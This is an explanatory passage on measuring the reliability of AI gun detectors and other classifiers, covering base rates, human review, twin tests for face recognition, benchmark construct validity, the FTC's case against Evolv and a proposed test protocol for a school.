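9 × 1/1,000,000 = 9 to a million,

or about one chance in 111,000. For an object in the school to have an even chance of being a gun, its score on the half-and-half test would have to be 99.9999%.

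If Allen's score was typical, the figures from Baltimore County suggest that Omnilert's scores there had a similar problem. Matthews reports that the company's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, then for every 10,000 flagged objects, the reviewers forwarded 400 alerts, and fewer than four of those required a call to the police. Calibrated scores for those 10,000 objects would have averaged roughly 0.04%.

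This is a rough comparison. Some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that needed no police wasn't necessarily a mistake. The other scores are not public, and Omnilert may not intend them as probabilities.

An operator who knows the base rate can correct the scores with the calculation above. A score of 90% would then appear as about 0.0009%, which might make a hurried reader more careful. The correction works only if harmless objects in the school are as easy to tell from guns as those in the test, so a new camera or a marching band's instruments can make the corrected scores wrong.

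### Leaving the decision to a person

A system can also abstain, leaving a case to a person when it is unsure. Suppose a muffin classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If it abstains whenever its highest score is below 80%, it might label 800 pictures and get 784 right, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 98%. A person then has to label the other 200, including 116 that the classifier would have got right.

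Abstention prevents only mistakes that come with low scores. The two-label classifier that labelled a bicycle a muffin with a score of 98% would not have abstained, and neither would a gun detector that labelled a bag of crisps a gun with a score of 90%. A gun detector also can't just abstain in uncertain cases, because raising no alert has the same effect as finding no gun. It has to send those cases to a person, as Omnilert's and ZeroEyes' systems do.

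Human review can remove most false alarms. Suppose a reviewer checks the alerts from the earlier detector, which raises 100 false alarms a day. The reviewer mistakenly approves 1% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 5% of the real guns. A second reviewer with the same error rates then checks whatever the first approved.

| | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Guns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
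| Software alone | 100 a day | 0.1% | 1% |
| After one reviewer | 1 a day | 9% | 6% |
| After two reviewers | 1 in 100 days | 90% | 11% |

The improvement is large, but each reviewer also dismisses some real guns. Review also costs money. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring service in Baltimore County costs $560,000 a year.

The last row is optimistic because it holds only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Both see the same image, and an object that looks enough like a gun to mislead the first reviewer is more likely than other objects to mislead the second. Human review is therefore worst at removing false alarms caused by look-alikes. A second reviewer helps more when given different evidence, such as another camera's view or the seconds of video before the alert. In Florida, though, a closer look at the image that had caused the lockdown was enough to raise doubts.

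Reviewers may also stop looking closely, because someone who dismisses 1,000 false alarms for every real gun has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. A school could check for this by occasionally inserting staged images of guns and counting how many the reviewers catch.

None of this reduces harm unless the reviewers' decision controls what happens next. At Kenwood, the officials' correct decision reached people as a separate message, while the original alert still opened and showed the suspicious image. Alerting fifteen people at once saves time when a gun is real, but it lets any one of them act on an alarm that others have dismissed. If the system had withheld the alert from everyone else until the safety staff confirmed it, the principal would never have received this one. Waiting for confirmation would also delay the response to a real gun by up to two minutes.

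### Telling identical twins apart

A look-alike test can help show that a system is reliable when it uses look-alikes that will occur in the system's actual use. Face recognition is the clearest example, because one identical twin may try to unlock the other's phone or travel on the other's passport.

To verify a face, a program compares the embeddings of two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their similarity score exceeds a threshold. A score means little until someone has measured how often photographs of different people score as high. Slides by Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, illustrate this with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent program gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and another gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because on each program fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people score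 as high. A program from 2014 gave the pair 2521, but 48% of its comparisons of different people scored at least that high.

A false match rate of one in two million may not show how often a program mistakes one twin for the other. If a tester pairs photographs of different people at random, hardly any pairs will be twins. The program could accept every pair of twins without much effect on the average, so twins need a separate test.

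Paone, Bowyer and colleagues (2014) tested seven face recognition algorithms on identical twins. They used 17,486 pictures of 126 pairs, all collected on the same day, and 6,864 pictures of 120 pairs that included photographs taken a year later. They varied lighting and facial expression, and compared results by age and gender. Under every condition, all seven algorithms were significantly worse at telling twins apart than at telling other people apart. Those algorithms are out of date, so the size of the difference doesn't apply to current products.

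NIST has since added twins to its own testing. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) reports on how accurately verification programs distinguish twins. Grother's slides list twins as a separate benchmark, alongside ordinary verification and searches for a face in a large collection. The slides describe NIST's benchmarks as independent, repeatable and "black box", meaning that the testers judge a program by its outputs without examining how it works inside.

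This kind of test resembles the muffin test in form, but a buyer can use the result to decide how to use the product. Suppose a phone accepts one stranger in a million and 60% of identical twins (both figures are invented). An owner without a twin can ignore the second figure, while an owner with one learns that the lock offers little protection against the twin and can use a passcode instead. Nobody can make a similar decision from a muffin score unless muffins and Chihuahuas turn up together where they use the system.

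Even so, the twin test measures only one part of reliability. It doesn't measure how often twins try to unlock each other's phones, how well the program works in a dark room, or whether a border guard checks anything else after the program reports a match.

### How long a test would have to run

The definition of reliability also includes a period without failure, and the rarer a failure is, the longer a test must run to rule it out. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, using human drivers as the standard. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

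The calculation is the one that bounds the error rate after a flawless run of muffin pictures, with miles in place of pictures. The bound to reach is the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe, a tester needs *n* miles without a death, where

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, and would have to drive further if there were a single death.

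More frequent failures are much easier to measure. The 2.3 million reported injuries in 2013 come to 77 per 100 million miles. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car did at least as well, and the same fleet could drive them in about nine weeks.

Some people reject the conclusion that test driving is hopeless. Driverless Future, a blog about self-driving cars, argues that the statistical argument contains serious mistakes and is untenable in its usual form. Engineers can also gather evidence without driving the 275 million miles, by studying near misses, which are more common than deaths, or by staging dangerous situations on a closed track. They then have to justify using those results to draw conclusions about deaths on real roads, a step the simple calculation avoids.

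The same difficulty applies to measuring how often a gun detector misses guns, but not to measuring how often it raises false alarms. In the invented school, 100 false alarms a day allow a good estimate of the false-alarm rate within a week. But to show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of guns, a tester would need about 300 guns in a row without a miss. With one gun every ten days, that would take more than eight years, and somebody would also have to find every gun the detector missed.

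A school can shorten this by having staff carry replica guns past the cameras when no students are there. Three hundred trials might take a few days. They would measure how well the detector performs when a cooperative adult holds a replica in view of a working camera in an empty corridor. An attacker, however, may hide the gun until the last moment, as seems to have happened at Antioch. The supplier may also update the software during the contract, and the school would then have to decide whether the earlier trials still counted.

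## Whether a pass supports a claim about a product

Suppose a company shows a school board that its software can label all sixteen thumbnails in Zack's grid. The board concludes that the software is reliable and will recognise a gun in a corridor. The board is assuming that sixteen well-known pictures are enough, that they resemble the images from the school's cameras, that counting correct answers measures what the school cares about, and that the model is the whole product.

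### From sixteen thumbnails to a corridor

A perfect score on sixteen pictures is compatible with an error rate of up to 17%, and contamination may explain some of the correct answers. These are faults of Zack's grid, not of look-alike tests in general. Anyone could address them by photographing 300 new muffins and dogs and keeping the pictures private, but the test would lose some of its appeal because outsiders couldn't check the score.

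School cameras also rarely film close-ups like those in the test. A system that can tell look-alikes apart may still miss a rifle against a white wall, even though people find the rifle easier. Someone who can lift 100 kilograms can lift 50 because weights fall on a single scale of difficulty, but models don't seem to have a scale that matches ours. GPT-5, for example, was far better at counting chess pieces than animals' legs, which people find easy to count.

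Miller and colleagues found straight-line relationships between accuracy on familiar pictures and accuracy on new ones, which better support the defender's case. But nobody seems to have looked for such a relationship with look-alike scores.

A count of correct answers gives every mistake the same weight and doesn't account for how rare guns are. No test of a model can include that base rate, because it depends on the school. But a useful test would provide the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the school's threshold, and a forced choice between "muffin" and "Chihuahua" provides neither.

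The school is also buying reviewers, alerts and procedures. Engineers often test components separately, which is useful here because reviewers who see only the model's alerts can't catch a gun the model misses. The whole system's detection rate therefore can't exceed the model's, but the system can still perform much worse than the model. In Baltimore County, the police came even though officials had already cancelled the alert about the crisp packet.

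### What the test is good for

Look-alike tests are still useful to someone who rejects the board's conclusion. If a company claims that its model sees as well as a person, and the model calls a Chihuahua a muffin in a sharp picture that any adult could label, that mistake is a good reason to doubt the claim.

The test costs almost nothing. A buyer can run it on new pictures without the company's help and show the result to people who know no statistics. Parents and journalists have few other ways to check a commercial model.

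Repeating the test can also reveal that a product has got worse. An ordinary classifier gives the same file the same scores every time, so if it labels 300 look-alikes correctly in May but only 280 of them in June, something has changed. Even pictures from the training data are useful for this, because the tester is comparing the product with an earlier version of itself. A chatbot's answers vary, so the tester would have to ask it about each picture several times before and after an update.

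Real failures also often involve look-alikes. Detectors have mistaken a crisp packet and a clarinet for guns, and laptops set off the scanners in Baltimore City. Mistakes of this kind have already brought armed police to a school, and a company that has never tested its product on look-alikes has overlooked them.

None of these points makes a pass evidence of reliability. For that, the defender must also claim that abilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at look-alikes is probably good at other visual tasks. This is partly true, since networks that did better on ImageNet usually did better on new photographs too. But a trend across many models is weak evidence about the gaps in one of them. GPT-4o, for example, was much better at saying whether a canvas contained a certain thing than at saying where it was. Outside vision, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural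 and predictive tests of validity give conflicting results for economic benchmarks of leading AI models, so a tidy pattern among scores doesn't guarantee that they predict anything else.

### Why a failure usually tells more than a pass

How much a result tells a buyer depends on how often good and bad products pass. Suppose half of all gun detectors are good enough for a school. If a share *g* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones pass a test, then

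chance that a detector is good after a pass = *g* / (*g* + *b*),

chance that it is good after a failure = (1 − *g*) / ((1 − *g*) + (1 − *b*)).

The pass rates in this table are invented.

| Test | Good detectors that pass | Bad detectors that pass | Chance of being good after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy look-alikes | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Hard objects from the school | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
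| Hard pictures of muffins and dogs | 30% | 25% | 55% | 48% |

With easy look-alikes, a pass hardly changes the initial 50% chance that a detector is good, because most bad detectors pass too. A failure is much stronger evidence, because good detectors rarely fail. Popular tests that nearly every new model can solve are usually like this.

A failure is no more informative than a pass when the test has little to do with the product's job. A gun detector may never have learned what a muffin is, so its failure on muffins is almost no evidence of how well it detects guns. If the test uses difficult objects from the school where the detector will be used, both a pass and a failure are strong evidence.

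The wording of the claim matters too. One mistake refutes the claim that a product "never confuses a dog with a muffin", but not the claim that it "is right about 99% of such pictures". A product with exactly 99% accuracy would make at least one mistake in sixteen pictures about 15% of the time. Two or more mistakes would be better evidence against the 99% claim, because they would occur only about 1% of the time.

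A failure can also be the tester's fault. The answer key may list a cupcake as a muffin, or the upload may have shrunk the picture until nobody could make out what it showed. And someone looking for failures who tries 100 pictures on a system that is right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake to post online.

Isolated successes, like isolated failures, don't show how often a system is right. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) contrasts a detector that identified six real firearms in one district with a similar system elsewhere that mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon.

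### Construct validity

Researchers who study tests call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from people's answers to questions.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to AI. A benchmark is a test, made up of a dataset and a scoring method, that researchers share to compare systems. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold odd collections, such as things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

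Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet has the same problem when people treat it as a measure of vision in general. Its labels come from an existing English word list and range from specific dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In a 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. They think adding more pictures wouldn't solve the problem, because any finite collection reflects somebody's choices.

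Raji and colleagues also warn against using benchmark scores in advertising. In January 2021, Microsoft described a language model's score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, as an important milestone toward general AI. They also say that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, cheated on ImageNet to support claims about its products.

Their paper offers an argument rather than measurements. They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and telling muffins from Chihuahuas is concrete. By their standard, the score is misused when someone presents it as evidence about vision in general or about a gun detector.

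*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how common such problems are in tests of language models. Of 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 of them and answered a list of questions about each.

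| Finding | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compare the results with people's | 32.4% |
| Compare them with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Of the benchmarks that define what they measure, 47.8% measure a concept whose meaning experts dispute. About 59% of all the benchmarks either measure a disputed concept or don't define what they measure. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-life tasks.

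These percentages are approximate. Forty-six of the papers had two reviewers each, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out tests that companies publish on their own.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the review, that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack construct validity or evidence for it. This goes beyond what Bean and colleagues counted, because a paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, though its readers can't tell whether it does.

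Bean and colleagues illustrate their advice with GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but find it less clear that it tests "logical reasoning". Generalizing from a score on these muffin images to vision as a whole raises the same problem. The table applies the main kinds of evidence for construct validity to Zack's grid.

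| Kind of validity | Question | Zack's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a test of the property? | Yes, people see the point at once |
| Content | Does it cover every important part? | No, only two classes in tight close-ups |
| Predictive | Does the score predict later performance? | Nobody seems to have checked |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same property? | Nobody seems to have checked |
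| Discriminant | Is the score free of other influences? | No, the layout and memory of the meme can affect it |

The grid is persuasive because of its face validity, but a buyer mostly needs predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. Having many questions also doesn't guarantee content validity. The same paper cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about a system's ability to evade human oversight.

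### What Evolv promised

A dispute over Evolv's scanners shows what can happen when a company claims more than its tests support. Baltimore City's high schools use the company's Express scanner. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields, not pictures, to detect the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through. Look-alikes are still a problem, because a laptop can resemble a weapon to the scanner even if it doesn't to a person.

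In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint against Evolv, alleging that the company had falsely advertised that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. Evolv had also claimed that Express was faster and more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%.

According to the complaint, a student brought a seven-inch knife into a school in October 2022 without the scanner detecting it and stabbed another student. School officials responded by raising the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. If half of harmless visitors set off an alert, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning.

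The complaint also concerned a test report from a sports security centre, which Evolv had advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party". Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, says the complaint alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment and remove negative information from the report. NBC Chicago reports that a 25-page version became public in 2022, while Evolv withheld a 52-page version. A trade publication was mistakenly sent the longer version after a records request. It showed that Express detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and detected only 58% of knives. Muffin tests have an advantage here because anyone can reproduce the result, so the company can't edit it.

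Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and paid no money. Evolv Technology (2024) said it was pleased that the FTC hadn't challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. That is a generous reading, because by Ferguson's account the complaint alleged that Express didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings.

A judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. Its text, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), lists ten subjects on which Evolv's claims must not be misleading and must be supported by "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The order permits claims that meet this standard, although EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that the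 settlement stops Evolv from making any claims on these subjects.

The list treats detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, and doing both at once as separate claims. A scanner can detect weapons at a high sensitivity setting and ignore harmless items at a low one. The third claim requires it to do both at the same setting, which is what a school needs.

Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded schools that had first run a trial of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more scanners after using their first ones for over 45 days. These schools presumably had a better chance to judge the product for themselves.

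Many customers were satisfied. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman found several districts that planned to keep their scanners, though an affiliate of the article's publisher owned Evolv shares at the time. One security director had asked law enforcement professionals to walk through with "every weapon imaginable" before he trusted the system. In Prince William County, the recorded number of weapons other than firearms fell by 72% in the first year, which could mean that students brought fewer or that the scanners missed more.

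The two sets of figures below show how much results can vary for one company's scanners. Cera and Koppelman obtained the first through a records request, and EFF published the second. The last column assumes one alert for each weapon.

| Place | Scans | False alerts | Weapons found | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools in Dorchester County, Maryland | 145,460 | 33,392 | 123 | 0.4% |
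| New York subway | 2,749 | 118 | 12 | 9% |

About 23% of the scans in Dorchester County produced a false alert, compared with 4% in New York. The settings may have differed, and students carry more laptops than most passengers. Neither set of figures includes the weapons the scanners missed.

Evolv has continued to grow since the order. Its scanners were in more than 800 schools according to the complaint, and the company reported more than 1,500 school buildings in 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports 70 new customers in the second quarter of that year. The company now describes Express more cautiously in places. It says the system "is designed to" screen visitors effectively, which describes its purpose, not its results. Investors also sued over statements about effectiveness and filed a second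 amended complaint in January 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The order binds only Evolv and people acting with it. In the European Union, *Article 15* of the AI Act will require AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

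A 2026 amendment delayed the article's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products under EU safety laws. A gun detector in a school wouldn't necessarily count as high-risk, because Annex III's entries on education concern matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in exams.

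Article 15 requires the company to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum accuracy (European Commission, *Article 15*). A company could presumably include a look-alike score, but a single test before sale wouldn't show consistent performance over the product's lifetime. The article treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, so even a good accuracy score wouldn't show that the product meets the cybersecurity requirement.

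*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One obvious difficulty is the word "appropriate", since an accuracy that is high enough for a photo album may be far too low for a system that can call armed police.

### A test for a school gun detector

A school that wants better evidence can start with the claim the company would like to make, such as "Our software detects guns and ignores harmless objects." To test this claim, the school has to define a detection and a false alarm. A gun might count as detected if someone holds it in view of a working camera for two seconds and staff receive an alert within 30 seconds. A false alarm might be any alert about a harmless object that reaches staff after the company's reviewers have seen it.

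The company then uses one software version and one threshold for the whole test. Otherwise it could measure detection at high sensitivity and false alarms at low sensitivity, and advertise two results that no school could get at the same time.

**Look-alikes.** The school picks 60 objects that people bring there, such as phones, umbrellas, drumsticks, glue guns, clarinets and crisp packets. Earlier false alarms are a good source of ideas. Volunteers hold each object in five ways, for instance near the hip, at arm's length, against the shoulder, half out of a bag and while handing it to someone. The positions vary because the position of Allen's hand and the way the Florida student held his clarinet helped cause those mistakes. Some volunteers should wear camouflage or bulky coats.

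The test uses the school's own cameras, chosen at random from each type of location, including entrances, corridors, the sports hall and the car park after dark. Staff keep the recordings private so that the company can't train its software on them.

Sixty objects held in five ways make 300 trials. If none causes an alert, the rule of three seems to put the false-alarm rate for such objects below 1%. But a detector that ignores an umbrella near someone's hip will probably ignore the same umbrella at arm's length, so the trials aren't independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

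1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of trials per object and *r* is the correlation between trials with the same object. If *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 3, and the 300 trials are worth only 100 independent ones. The upper bound is then 3%. The cautious choice is to assume that all five trials with an object always have the same result. This leaves 60 independent trials and a bound of 4.9%. More objects would therefore help more than more ways of holding them.

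**Ordinary days.** The school also runs the system for 30 ordinary school days and counts false alarms, because nobody knows how often the 60 objects, or others that resemble guns, appear in front of the cameras. If 12 false alarms occur, the average is 0.4 a day. The month could have been unusually quiet by chance, but a standard calculation for counts of rare events puts the true rate below 0.65 a day with 95% confidence. The school should include a day with band practice or a play, since a month without one could make the system look better than it is.

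When no students are present, volunteers carry replica guns past the school's cameras 300 times, with a new combination of replica, person and camera each time. The police must know about these trials in advance. The company's reviewers shouldn't know when the trials take place, because they might look more carefully than usual. If the system detects 294 of the 300 replicas, the school can be 95% confident that it detects at least 96% of replicas under these conditions.

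That average may hide a weakness with small guns, like the ones Express missed in the longer report. If 30 of the trials used very small handguns and the system detected them all, the bound for those guns alone would be only about 90%.

Finally, the school tests how people respond by running 20 drills in which safety staff cancel a false alert and observers check whether anyone acts on it anyway. Even 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, but a single failure could reveal the kind of problem that brought police to Kenwood High School.

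The table shows which sentences these results would support.

| Result | A brochure could say | It could not say |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 in Zack's grid | "Labelled all sixteen pictures in a well-known muffin grid" | "Reliable image recognition" |
| No alerts for 60 objects | "None of 60 everyday objects caused an alert in a staged test" | "Ignores harmless objects" |
| 12 false alarms in 30 days | "Fewer than one false alarm per school day on average at the test school" | "Fewer than one false alarm per day at your school" |
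| 294 of 300 replicas detected | "Detects at least 96% of replica guns held in clear view at the test school" | "Detects 96% of guns" |
| No failures in 20 drills | "Nobody acted on a cancelled alert in 20 drills" | "A false alarm will never bring the police" |

The third and fourth sentences each rely on a calculation that gives a false bound up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. A company that tested its product at twenty schools and advertised only the best result would be far more likely to make such an error. It should publish every result, and someone it can't overrule should write the report.

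No result from this test would justify the claim "detects all weapons", because a system with a flawless run could still miss some weapons in use, and the test doesn't include knives. The test wouldn't justify "prevents shootings" either. Shootings are rare at any one school, so supporting that claim would require comparing many similar schools with and without the system over many years.

The sentences in the table also apply only to the version and threshold the school tested. After each update, the company could run the new version on the saved recordings and compare its alerts with the old ones. This would catch many new mistakes in the software without another round of tests with volunteers, but the school would have to repeat the drills if the update changed how alerts reach people.
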